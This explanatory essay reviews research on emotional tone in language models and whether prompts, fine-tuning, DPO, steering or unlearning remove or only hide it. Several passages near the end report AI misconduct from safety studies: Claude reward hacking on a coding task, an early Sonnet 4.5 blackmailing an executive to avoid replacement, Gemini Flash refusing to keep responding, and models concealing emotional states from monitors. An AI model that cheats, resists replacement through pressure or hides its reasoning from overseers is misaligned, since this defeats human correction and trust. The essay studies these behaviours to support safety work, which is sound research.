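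OpenAI later had the opposite problem, as users found GPT-5 too formal. In August 2025 it announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier" in response. In the announcement, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) introduced a model that was "warmer by default" and experimental controls that let users adjust warmth and the number of emoji. When OpenAI replaced the default model again in May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported more personalisation and fewer unnecessary emoji.

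The sample replies from November suggest that warmth isn't a single quantity a company can turn up or down. A user had spilled coffee before a meeting and worried about looking like an idiot. GPT-5 opened with conventional sympathy, saying it was really sorry. The supposedly warmer GPT-5.1 didn't apologise, but reassured the user immediately and wrote more like a familiar friend. OpenAI did not explain how it made this change, so it could have come from training, standing instructions or both.

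### Is post-training only a change of style?

An influential view from 2023 is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and ability from pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it a style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, compared the predictions of base models and assistants token by token. The two versions preferred the same token in most positions and differed mainly on stylistic words, such as those that introduce an answer or add a safety warning. The paper also confirmed that a few well-chosen examples in the prompt can make a base model behave much like an assistant.

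If post-training mostly changes style, that suggests it is important for emotional tone, because tone is largely a matter of style. Post-training would then act on the part of the model's behavior that a developer would want to change.

Counting the tokens on which two models agree can also make the effect of post-training look smaller than it is. Suppose post-training changes only the first five tokens of a 100-token reply, from "Here are some options for" to "Oh no, I'm so sorry". Given the sympathetic opening, the base model may predict the same remaining tokens as the assistant. The two models would then agree on 95% of the reply, but if each wrote its own reply from the beginning, the base model's would be practical and the assistant's would be sympathetic.

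The results from Gemma suggest that post-training does more than add a polite opening. After neutral openings of 20 tokens, the Gemma assistant still introduced high frustration three times as often as its base model. In Claude, post-training also reduced the preference for harmful activities, so it changed more than wording. The 2023 work studied models that had much less reinforcement learning than current ones, so its findings may understate what post-training does now.

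The older view does explain why the emotion vectors, and the situations that activate them, survive post-training so well. The base model already has most of what it needs to write sadly or warmly. Post-training can therefore change tone a lot with comparatively little data, because it only has to change when the model uses these abilities.

### Base models that have read chatbot transcripts

All these comparisons use the base model to show what a model learns from human text. That was reasonable before late 2022, but newer base models have also been trained on chatbot text from the web. The Olmo 3 models, including the one Soligo and colleagues tested, were also trained on some instruction data before post-training.

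The base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already imitate a modern chatbot quite closely. Its reply about being withdrawn from service included a description of itself as an assistant created by Anthropic "to be helpful, harmless, and honest", which is how the company describes its own aims. Anthropic doesn't explain where the phrase came from. It may have come from articles about Claude, transcripts of earlier Claude models or data that Anthropic added on purpose.

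This affects the evidence on warmth more than the evidence on frustration. Chatbot transcripts contain a lot of polite sympathy, so the active "loving" vector in Claude's base model could partly reflect the post-training of earlier assistants. A comparison with the finished model would then attribute to pretraining a tone that came from another company's post-training. Breakdowns like Gemma's are much rarer in such transcripts, so if chatbot text affected the base models' frustration at all, it probably reduced it.

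A cleaner test would use a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The older experiments are a partial substitute, because the network that learned sentiment from Amazon reviews in 2017 and the chatbots trained on Reddit threads in 2019 had no text from modern assistants to learn from. They show that human text is enough to teach a model to express feelings. It's less clear whether human text alone would teach the steady, courteous sympathy of today's assistants.

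The mixture also makes the tone harder to remove by filtering. A developer who removed emotional writing by people but kept the chatbot transcripts would leave in thousands of examples of the Assistant consoling users. These examples might influence the new assistant more than a novel or a forum thread would, because they show the character it will play.

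## Can prompts or later training suppress the tone without damaging the model?

Gemma's outbursts are a good test case because they are extreme enough to measure and any developer would want fewer of them. Soligo and colleagues tried reassuring prompts, supervised fine-tuning and DPO on the 27-billion-parameter assistant without changing its pretraining data. DPO almost eliminated the outbursts, prompts helped somewhat, and supervised fine-tuning failed. Other researchers have used similar methods to make assistants warmer, colder or less human-like, and their results give a better idea of the side effects.

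### Instructions

An instruction adds text to the conversation without changing the model's parameters. The model then predicts each word of its reply from the whole conversation, including the instruction.

A prompt is often enough to produce an emotion. Llama 3.2 3B expressed the emotion it was told to express in almost 99% of replies. Preventing an emotion over several turns seems to be harder, at least in Gemma. Soligo and colleagues began the puzzle conversations with reassurance, such as a passage describing the model as "naturally calm and centered". They also added encouragement to each later message, for example that proving a puzzle impossible counts as a win. In three-turn conversations, this reduced average frustration from 4.3 to 2 on their 0–10 scale. But 10.5% of the replies still scored 5 or more. Models outside the Gemma and Gemini families all had lower rates, even without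 reassurance.

The researchers designed these conversations to provoke frustration, so a developer who used the same prompts would probably see far fewer outbursts in ordinary use. The prompts also offered only reassurance, and a direct instruction to keep emotion out of the reply may or may not work better.

The rest of the conversation also has a large effect. When the team replaced the rejections with neutral messages such as "Continue", average frustration stayed at about 1.7, even though Gemma still hadn't solved the puzzles. In another variation, the team kept the rejections but replaced each of Gemma's earlier replies with a short placeholder. By the fifth turn, about 14% of replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% when the earlier replies were visible. Much of the despair therefore came from Gemma continuing its own gloomy text, as expected of a model trained to continue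 documents.

Developers can't stop users from rejecting answers, but they could remove emotional passages from the model's earlier replies before each new turn. Deleting whole replies, as the researchers did, would also delete the record of what the model had already tried.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to make a set of example replies more likely. To get calm examples, Soligo and colleagues took replies that Gemma had written with the reassuring prompts and kept only the conversations in which every reply scored 0 or 1. They then deleted the reassurance so that Gemma would learn to stay calm without it. The dataset contained 650 calm replies and 500 ordinary examples to protect Gemma's other abilities. For both this and DPO, they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

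The fine-tuning did not reduce frustration, even on number puzzles like those in the examples. Frustration rose slightly when the team used replies in the style of a teacher who enjoys explaining why a puzzle is impossible.

| Version of Gemma | Words per answer: puzzles with emotional rejections | Words per answer: simple questions | Highest frustration score in eight-turn puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
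| Original | 447 | 321 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned on calm replies | 836 | 481 | 9 |
| Fine-tuned on teacher-style replies | 1,074 | 704 | 9 |
| DPO | 433 | 342 | 3 |

The researchers suspect that fine-tuning failed partly because it made the answers longer, which left more room for emotional remarks. But this doesn't explain why the answers got longer when the calm examples averaged only 380 words, compared with 698 for Gemma's usual answers to the same questions. Fine-tuning may also have failed because the dataset contained no frustrated replies, so training made calm replies more likely without directly making frustrated ones less likely.

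Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's tone, although it failed with one model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) used it to make five models warmer. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with users and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies.

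The warmth scores came from a metric in Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's *HumT DumT* (2025). It uses GPT-2, a small older model, to estimate whether a text is more likely to follow phrases like "The friend said" than phrases like "The stranger said". All five models' scores rose sharply over two passes through the training data, and human raters also found the new replies warmer.

On questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract presumably describe the worst-affected cases. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. The gap depended more on what the user added to the question.

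| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| An expression of happiness, sadness or anger | 8.9 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 |

In an example from a summary by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm model replied that there were lots of differing opinions.

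The control experiment matters more for a developer who wants less warmth. The team trained three of the models on the same conversations, but with the replies rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Making the models colder did little damage to their accuracy and sometimes improved it.

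Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth, so the directness of the cold replies could explain some of the accuracy. Cold training also made GPT-4o more prone to sudden drops in performance, and the team had to train it more gently. All five models are older than today's leading assistants.

The researchers also tried adding warmth through a system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before the conversation. This increased errors less than fine-tuning did, and less consistently. Even so, one model's accuracy fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

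Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so models may learn from human text that warm speakers avoid contradicting people. If so, the errors, like the tone, come from the training data. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. GPT-4o may also have added some of the agreeableness when it rewrote the messages, since the team checked only a sample of 50 against the originals.

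### Direct preference optimisation

DPO also changes the parameters, but it uses rejected replies as well as preferred ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the method and found that it controlled the sentiment of a model's text better than an established form of reinforcement learning. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(b \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)}.$$

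Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the preferred reply and $b$ is the rejected one. The model being trained gives a reply probability $\pi$, and the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training, gives it probability $\pi_0$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the pairs.

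The quantity $m$ is the log-ratio margin. It measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply and away from the rejected one. At the start, the two models are identical, so $m = 0$ and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, the value Soligo and colleagues used, and that the margin rises to 20. The loss is then

$$-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 20) = -\log 0.88 \approx 0.13.$$

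A margin of 20 could mean that the calm reply has become $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as before and the frustrated reply 22,000 times less likely. But a reply has hundreds of tokens, and if the change were spread evenly over 500 of them, each would become only about 2% more or less likely. Much of the change probably falls on the words that distinguish the two replies. This may be how DPO can change a model's tone without changing most of its other behaviour.

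The reference model limits the change because the loss depends only on the shift away from it, and each further shift reduces the loss by less. Each pair's influence on the parameters is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is 0.5 at the start and, if $\beta$ is 0.1, falls to 0.12 at a margin $m$ of 20. The influence fades sooner with a larger $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss reaches 0.13 at a margin of 4.

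This limit is soft. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit, and nothing in the formula stops the margin from growing further. The formula also depends only on the difference between the replies, so training could lower the probability of both as long as it lowers that of the rejected reply more. Keeping the training short also limits the change. Soligo and colleagues went through 280 pairs once, in batches of eight, for a total of 35 updates.

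Each of their pairs matched a frustrated reply, scored 3 or more, with a calm reply to the same puzzle at the same point in the conversation. The frustrated replies were mostly mild. Two-thirds scored exactly 3, and only 33 of the 280 scored 5 or more.

After this training, Gemma's average rate of high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. All the training pairs came from number puzzles of up to three turns, but frustration also fell in eight-turn conversations, with angry users and on factual questions. In a separate test, a Claude model spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke anger, fear, depression or frustration. Gemma's scores fell to about the level of Llama 70B and Qwen 32B, although OLMo and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models still scored lower.

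The researchers found no drop in scores on benchmarks of competition mathematics, graduate-level science, reasoning and resistance to common misconceptions. Gemma also did as well as before on EmoBench, which tests how well a model understands emotions and applies that understanding.

This is strong evidence that a developer can suppress a model's tone without removing the text that taught it. A few hundred examples were enough to change what Gemma wrote. Its pretraining data stayed the same, and so did its original parameters, because the team used LoRA.

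However, the result covers only one kind of tone in one model, and DPO didn't make Gemma unemotional. In one of the preferred replies, which the judge had scored 0, Gemma wrote that it felt terrible for leading the user on a wild goose chase. After training, it told one persistent user, "You are relentless, and I appreciate that!" Warmth appears in many more kinds of conversation than despair, so 280 puzzle answers might not be enough to suppress it.

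The retraining was also better at preventing frustrated replies than at stopping them once they had started. The researchers took extremely frustrated replies, cut off the last 200 tokens, paraphrased the rest and had the retrained model continue. The new text still showed high frustration in 38% of cases, a lower rate than the original assistant's but about the same as the base model's.

Cheng and colleagues used DPO to reduce human-like tone in general. To score a text $s$, they again used GPT-2:

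$$T(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{“He said” or “She said”, then } s)}{P(\text{“It said”, then } s)}.$$

The metric for human-like tone gives a greeting such as "Hello!" a positive score and a string of code a negative one. In assistants' replies, high scores were associated with warmth and social closeness, so training against human-like tone would probably reduce warmth too. Cheng and colleagues report that DPO made replies less human-like without harming performance. Annotators preferred the new replies because they were more informative and more accurate about what a model can do. But the metric uses only the first 300 characters of a reply, so a model could lower its score a lot just by dropping a friendly opening.

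The team also compared preferred and rejected replies in more than 400,000 examples from existing datasets and found that people tended to prefer the less human-like ones. Some users thought phrases like "happy to help" made replies wordier and less informative. This seems to conflict with the complaints that led OpenAI to make GPT-5 warmer. Perhaps the people in these datasets mostly wanted information, while those who complained wanted company.

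Cheng and colleagues conclude that assistants get their human-like tone from post-training rather than web text, because assistants' replies scored higher than typical web pages. This conclusion doesn't follow, since most web pages aren't replies to anyone. A base model continuing a conversation might also score higher than the average web page.

### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations, not its parameters, so a developer can adjust the strength for each reply. Anthropic tested how steering affected sycophancy and harshness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using conversations in which users made implausible claims or pressed the model to change its answer.

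Steering the model towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while steering it away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering it towards "desperate", "angry" or "afraid" also made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy.

In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was now scared to paint disasters. Without steering, Claude politely explained how coincidence and selective memory could create this impression. It also acknowledged the user's fear and suggested talking to someone about the anxiety. The other versions were quite different:

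- With the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, Claude suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition and shouldn't fear this gift.
- With the same vector subtracted, Claude rejected the belief more bluntly. It asked for evidence but left out both the acknowledgement of the user's fear and the suggestion to talk to someone.
- With the "calm" vector subtracted, Claude swore, declared that the user was having a mental breakdown and demanded in capital letters that they see a psychiatrist.

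The reply with less "loving" was still accurate, but it had lost the part a frightened person might need most. The reply with less "calm" shows that subtracting an emotion's vector can push the activations past the neutral point and towards the opposite emotion, which for "calm" is something like panic. A developer who wants a flat tone would need to keep the activations near the neutral point. Removing the emotion directions altogether made an image-reading model worse at recognising emotions.

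The link between warmth and sycophancy also appears without steering. When a user wrote that their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights, the "loving" vector was strongly active as Claude validated the experience and became less active when Claude gently pushed back.

These results fit those of Ibrahim and colleagues, who also found that warmer models agreed more often with false beliefs. They suggest, too, that cold models can be needlessly harsh, which an accuracy test would miss because a harsh reply can still be correct.

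Developers may be able to make a model honest without making it harsh. Anthropic suggests training models to disagree honestly but warmly, as a trusted adviser would. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples from skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though they say it is an open question whether this would preserve both. Claude's unsteered reply to the painter was both kind and sceptical, so the two are compatible at least some of the time.

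### Skills that benchmarks may miss

The warm models are a reason to be cautious about Gemma's clean benchmark results. The warm models did about as well as the originals in mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often, and only the smallest did noticeably worse on general knowledge. But all five made more mistakes when answering questions in conversation. They also did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Soligo and colleagues tested Gemma on TruthfulQA, so they might have noticed a similar problem if Gemma had one.

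They would have been less likely to detect a loss of social skill, because a model can understand a grieving person's feelings well enough to pass EmoBench and still write a stiff reply.

The benchmarks didn't cover creative writing either. Fiction often needs characters who give up, blame themselves or fall apart, and training on the DPO pairs made this kind of language less likely. The pairs included only the Assistant's own answers to puzzles, so its stories may be unaffected. But the calmer tone spread from puzzles to other subjects, and it could also have spread to fictional characters. Readers could test this by comparing stories from before and after the training without knowing which was which.

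In a post about the work, Soligo and colleagues write that near-zero emotional expression probably isn't the right goal. They don't recommend their own fix as a general remedy, partly because a more capable model might only learn to hide the emotion. They would prefer that developers give models a stable emotional character during post-training.

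## Does suppression remove the tendency or only hide it?

The best argument for removing emotional text from the training data is that later training may make emotional output rare without removing the tendency to produce it. DPO reduced Gemma's rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3%, which divides the odds of an outburst by about 180. But the odds also depend on the conversation, and an unusual one that multiplied them by 180 would make outbursts as common as before. A model never trained on despairing text would have no such tendency for a conversation to bring out.

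When Soligo and colleagues had the retrained Gemma model continue replies that began in extreme frustration, its old tone often returned. None of the models in that test consistently recovered from such openings, so retraining didn't cause this weakness.

However, a model's ability to write despairingly doesn't prove that it still has a tendency to despair. Gemma needs to represent despair to follow a sad novel or answer a user who has given up, so any sensible retraining would preserve that ability. Training has only hidden the tendency if the internal representation of despair still becomes active when Gemma fails at a puzzle but the text stays calm. If the representation stays inactive, training has removed the tendency in that situation. The difference matters because an active representation could still influence what Gemma does, even when its tone gives no warning.

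### How easily the tone comes back

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, tested how much emotion assistants express by default and whether an instruction changes this. They collected about 400,000 short texts in the style of Reddit comments and sorted them into six emotions and a neutral category. Some were real comments, and a large model, Qwen3-32B, rewrote or invented the rest. Two small assistants replied to texts from this collection with either no special instruction or the system prompt "You are very emotional." Qwen3-32B then judged which emotion each reply expressed.

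The table shows how often a reply expressed the same emotion as the user's message.

| User's message | Qwen3-4B, no instruction | Qwen3-4B, "very emotional" | Llama 3.2 3B, no instruction | Llama 3.2 3B, "very emotional" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 17.8% | 9.0% | 15.5% | 19.8% |
| Disgust | 14.4% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Fear | 40.2% | 48.0% | 37.2% | 49.7% |
| Sadness | 56.4% | 94.9% | 49.0% | 82.1% |
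| Neutral | 82.7% | 20.6% | 87.7% | 33.1% |

By default, the assistants rarely answered anger with anger or disgust with disgust. Zhang and Zhong attribute this to a professional tone that suppresses negative emotion. A one-line instruction brought out a great deal of sadness and somewhat more fear, but not disgust. Anger became less common in Qwen and only slightly more common in Llama. The sadness was also indiscriminate, since only about 15% of the sad replies answered a sad message, compared with about half without the instruction.

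These results show that a short instruction can override the default tone, but they are weak evidence of suppressed anger. When a shop assistant stays polite to an angry customer, we don't usually conclude that he is hiding equal anger. The paper's labels are also unreliable in places. For example, one message in the "sadness" category contains only delighted compliments.

The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the user's emotion from the models' activations. The classifiers could still do this hundreds of tokens into a reply, and they detected anger and fear for longest. A model could therefore write calm text while its activations carried information about the user's anger.

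A conversation can also change a model's tone without any instruction. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that measures how closely the current persona resembles the usual Assistant. The Assistant is at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. Pushing the activations away from that end made models respond as if they were not AI assistants. Emotional conversations also moved the activations away from the Assistant end, and the models behaved less like assistants as a result.

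The same direction exists in base models, so post-training seems to select from a range of characters that the model already had. Training the Assistant to be calm may therefore have less effect on whatever character the model moves towards during a long and distressing conversation. The despairing openings may have moved Gemma away from the Assistant in a similar way, because a calm Assistant would be unlikely to have written them.

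Drift could also explain why short tests give false reassurance. Long, emotional conversations are the most likely to move a model away from the Assistant, and they are also where a developer would most want the calmer tone to hold.

### Emotions that the text doesn't show

Anthropic looked directly for representations of unexpressed emotion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers generated dialogues in which a speaker felt one emotion and displayed another. In one, Cameron has just missed a third promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the successful candidate will do well. The researchers paired each of 15 emotions with the other 14 and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations.

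They then computed a vector for each concealed emotion from the speaker's lines, using the same method as for the ordinary emotion vectors. They hoped these vectors would represent the speaker's inner state, but the ordinary documents that activated them showed people avoiding the subject. The vector for concealed anger was activated by people saying they weren't angry in situations where they might well have been. The one for concealed desperation was activated by someone brushing off a question about whether anything was wrong.

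The researchers therefore call these emotion deflection vectors. They represent an emotion that the situation implies but the speaker doesn't express, which isn't the same as a hidden feeling. The vectors for unexpressed positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have less reason to conceal happiness.

Steering with these vectors shows why a calm tone is ambiguous. The researchers had the model continue a dialogue in which David's grandmother has died and a friend offers to help him.

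| Change to the activations | David's reply |
|---|---|
| None | He feels lost without his grandmother |
| Adding the deflection vector for sadness | He is fine and just needs to be alone |
| Subtracting the ordinary "sad" vector | He is glad the friend is there and really excited |

A classifier that detects only open sadness might count both of the last two replies as successful suppression. To a human reader, though, the first sounds like a man hiding his grief and the second like a man who has none. Many people in human writing say they are fine when they aren't, so a model trained on it can learn to conceal emotions as well as express them.

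The emotion vectors also have less effect on what Claude writes about itself than on what it writes about other people. In one test, the researchers added an emotion vector while the model completed a sentence about how an unspecified man felt. With the "angry" vector, it described clenched fists and bared teeth. When the sentence was about Claude's own feelings, the model wrote with the same vector that it was functioning properly and ready to help. With the "desperate" vector, it described itself as functional and responsive.

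The vectors made the matching emotion words more likely in Claude's statements about itself, but the sentences it wrote were more muted and more often expressed doubt about whether it felt anything. The paper prints only one sentence per vector, so the contrast may be less consistent than these examples suggest. Still, a model's statement that it is calm does not reliably show which of its emotion vectors are active.

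An emotion vector can also change the model's actions without changing its tone. In one programming task, Claude had to add up a list of numbers faster than an honest solution could. It cheated in 30% of attempts without steering, and in all of them when the researchers added the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05. The published transcript from that steered run reads like ordinary technical work, with no clear sign of desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector at the same strength also made Claude cheat every time, but the text then showed obvious signs of desperation, with capital letters, self-interruptions and a question about whether it was supposed to "CHEAT".

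In a second case, the researchers put an early version of Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of attempts. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting the vector lowered the rate to zero.

In a similar scenario without steering, the "desperate" vector was highly active while the model decided on blackmail, but the email it then wrote was careful and professional. Its private reasoning mentioned how little time it had left, so someone reading it would have had some warning, which the email didn't give.

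These experiments show that an emotion representation can drive behaviour while the visible text stays composed, so a model can hide the tendency. They don't show that training against emotional expression causes this hiding, because the researchers either added the vector themselves or observed a model after its normal training. Weakening a negative emotion also doesn't always make a model safer. Subtracting the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, and the model's reasoning became more confident and showed fewer moral reservations.

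### What preference training changes inside a model

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) provides the classic evidence that preference training leaves the source of a behaviour in place. Andrew Lee and colleagues identified components of GPT-2 that promote toxic language, then used DPO to make the model less toxic. The training hardly changed these components, but it slightly shifted the model's activations so that they triggered the components less strongly. The researchers could make the model toxic again by adjusting its internals.

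This result supports the first half of the argument for data removal, because the toxic components survived and the behaviour could return. But if those components are mostly inactive, the model isn't producing toxicity internally and filtering it out at the last moment, so the result doesn't show concealment. The study also used a version of GPT-2 with less than 2% as many parameters as Gemma 27B, and abusive language is only one kind of emotional expression.

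LoRA left Gemma's original parameters unchanged, so removing the added ones would restore the original model. Soligo and colleagues investigated in two ways whether the representations of frustration still become active with the added parameters in place.

First, they repeated the DPO training but changed only some of the model's 62 layers each time.

| Layers trained | Effect on expressed frustration |
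|---|---|
| Last 20 | Too small to solve the problem |
| Last 30 | Close to that of training every layer |
| 25–30 only, or 30–35 only | Close to that of training every layer |
| 20–25 only, or 35–40 only | Slightly smaller |
| 40–50 only | Minimal |

To work, DPO had to change Gemma's middle layers, where the model probably represents what is happening more abstractly. DPO is therefore unlikely to have only taught Gemma to choose calmer words at the end of its processing, since changing the last layers should have been enough for that. This doesn't rule out a bypass like the one in GPT-2, because a change in the middle layers could steer the activations around mechanisms that remain intact.

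The second test measured emotion inside the model. The researchers took about 1,200 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary that describe one of six basic emotions. At a given layer, they calculated the score $\ell_w$ that each token $w$ would receive if the model made its prediction from that layer's activations. They then averaged the scores over the set of tokens $W_e$ for emotion $e$:

$$s_e = \frac{1}{|W_e|}\sum_{w \in W_e}\frac{\ell_w - \mu_w}{\sigma_w}.$$

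Here $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score over 500 samples of ordinary conversation. A score of 1 means the emotion's words are represented, on average, one standard deviation more strongly than usual. When measuring over a whole conversation, the team also corrected for changes that affected random words equally.

The original and retrained models processed the same frustrated replies, so any difference had to come from the models, not the text. In one long conversation, the original model's anger score averaged 0.6 by the end of the first turn. Sadness later replaced anger as the reply broke down into repeated sad faces. The retrained model's scores for both emotions stayed at or below 0.2. Across 12 conversations, negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 in the original model's layers and about 0.5 in the retrained model's.

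The original model's scores were already high before the first emotional word appeared. Retraining lowered these early scores too, which would be hard to explain if it had only taught Gemma to keep its frustration out of the text.

The measurement depends on emotion words, and DPO had trained Gemma away from replies full of them, so some of the drop might reflect only that Gemma had become less ready to use those words. The measurement could also miss an emotional state that the model represented in some other way. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect because researchers can check their measurements only against the sentiment of the text.

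The results from Claude partly answer this objection, because its deflection vectors for negative emotions still favoured words for the emotion the speaker was concealing. If retraining had taught Gemma to deflect sadness in the same way, a measure based on sad words might well have detected it. Looking for deflection vectors in the retrained Gemma would be a more direct test, but nobody seems to have done this. On the present evidence, DPO probably reduced Gemma's internal response to failure as well as its expression of that response.

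### Why more capable models might differ

Soligo and colleagues don't expect this reassuring result to apply to every model. They point out that Gemma's breakdowns are often incoherent, which suggests that it may not be able to manage its output strategically while a strong negative representation is active, though a more capable model might. If such a model still represented anger or disgust towards a user but had learned not to show it, it could act on that emotion in ways that nobody would predict from its polite replies.

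They also see signs that negative emotion leads to more coherent behaviour in larger models. Gemma tends to become incoherent, while Gemini Flash, after repeated rejections, announced that it would no longer respond to messages that just said "Wrong" or "Incorrect". The researchers speculate that future models might put less effort into frustrating tasks or refuse important safety instructions from users who seem hostile.

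The warning applies most strongly to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a developer penalises emotional language in that reasoning, it may stop revealing the problem while the cause remains. In the blackmail scenario, for example, the reasoning revealed far more than the email did.

Soligo and colleagues want developers to check that a model's internal signs of emotion match what it expresses. Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion vectors while a model is in use, so that strong activity in the "desperate" or "angry" vector could prompt closer scrutiny or human review. This would have caught the steered programming transcript, which gave a human reader little to notice. But monitoring works only for representations that researchers have already found, and Anthropic couldn't find a reliable signal of a lasting concealed emotion.

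### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means training a finished model to behave as if it had never seen certain data. A developer might hope to use it on emotional text to avoid the expense of pretraining a new model without that text. Researchers have often been able to recover unlearned behaviour, which suggests that unlearning frequently suppresses what a model learned instead of erasing it.

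Unlearning can therefore also hide a tendency without removing it, which is the problem that makes data removal attractive. A developer who used unlearning on a model's emotional tone would need the same internal checks as one who used DPO. Emotional tone is also harder to specify than a particular novel, where the developer can say exactly which text the model should forget. Condolences, complaints and apologies are scattered through the whole corpus and mixed with facts that the model should keep.

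Successful removal is hard to define precisely. The ideal comparison is a second model trained from the start without the unwanted text, but nobody would pay to build one just to check the first. Without that comparison, a developer can show only that the model no longer sounds emotional in tests after unlearning, and a model whose emotional tone was successfully suppressed would give the same results.

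### Would a model treat denial as concealment?

Some developers might go beyond a calmer tone and train an assistant to say it has no emotions. The persona selection model predicts this could backfire if the assistant is otherwise warm and personable. Most warm characters in human writing have feelings. If one denies having them, a reader may suspect the character is hiding something, and the language model may infer the same about the Assistant.

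An example with invented numbers shows how the inference works. Suppose that 95% of warm, personable characters have emotions and that 10% of those deny it. The other 5% have no emotions, and 90% of them say so. Out of 1,000 characters, 95 have emotions and deny them, while 45 deny having emotions truthfully. The probability that a character who denies having emotions is concealing them is therefore

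$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.10}{0.95 \times 0.10 + 0.05 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.095}{0.140} \approx 68\%.$$

The denial lowers the probability that the character has emotions from 95% to 68%, but it raises the probability that the character is concealing emotions from 9.5% to 68%. A developer who wanted an unemotional Assistant might therefore get one that the model treats as emotional and dishonest.

The answer depends heavily on what share of the relevant characters is assumed to have emotions. That share may be lower for the Assistant because it is an AI, and fiction contains unemotional computers as well as lonely ones. If only half of the relevant characters had emotions, the same denial would leave a 10% chance of concealment. Warm behaviour raises the chance. If a character with emotions is three times as likely to write a given warm reply as one without, seeing that reply as well as the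 denial raises the 68% to 86%. The argument for concealment is therefore much stronger for an affectionate assistant than for one that writes impersonally.

A training set would contain many denials, so it also matters whether characters deny emotions consistently. If each character decided afresh every time whether to deny having emotions, the chance that it was hiding them would fall from 68% after one denial to 19% after two and below 3% after three. But most people who hide their feelings at work probably do so consistently. If the 10% of emotional characters who deny their feelings always deny them, and the unemotional ones are equally consistent, further denials add no information and the chance stays at 68%.

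More worryingly, Anthropic warns that a model that learns to hide its emotional representations might become more secretive or dishonest in general, much as training on insecure code led other models to express harmful wishes. There is some evidence that hiding emotions and hiding information are related inside a model. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts became active both when the model failed to reveal information it had and when it processed stories about characters hiding their thoughts or feelings.

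The same reasoning applies to training a model to be always cheerful. If training rewards the Assistant for responding eagerly to abusive users, the model might infer that the Assistant is frustrated and lying about it. A developer can avoid some of this risk by not training the model to make false or doubtful claims. An assistant that declines to reveal its instructions is more honest than one that claims to have none. Similarly, an assistant can write plainly without insisting that it feels nothing, and it could say that whether it has feelings is unsettled.

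The Gemma experiment doesn't test this prediction, because its training pairs rewarded calm answers to puzzles, not denials of emotion. A proper test would train three copies of the same model. One would learn to reply warmly and deny having emotions, another to reply just as warmly but say it's unsettled whether it has them, and a third to deny having emotions in a flat, impersonal style. Researchers would then compare how honest the copies were on unrelated subjects and check whether deflection vectors became active when a copy denied having emotions.

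If the persona argument is right, the warm copy that denies having emotions should be the least honest of the three and show the most deflection. The argument would be much weaker if all three were equally honest and the deflection vectors stayed inactive. No published study seems to have made this comparison, so the prediction that training a model to deny having emotions teaches it to conceal remains untested.

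## What would removing the training data involve, and what would it cost?

A developer who doesn't trust prompts or later training to get rid of an emotional tone could try to build a model that never learns it. This would take five steps:

1. Decide what counts as emotional text.
2. Train a classifier to recognise it.
3. Run the classifier over the whole corpus and delete the documents or passages it flags.
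4. Pretrain a new model on the remaining text.
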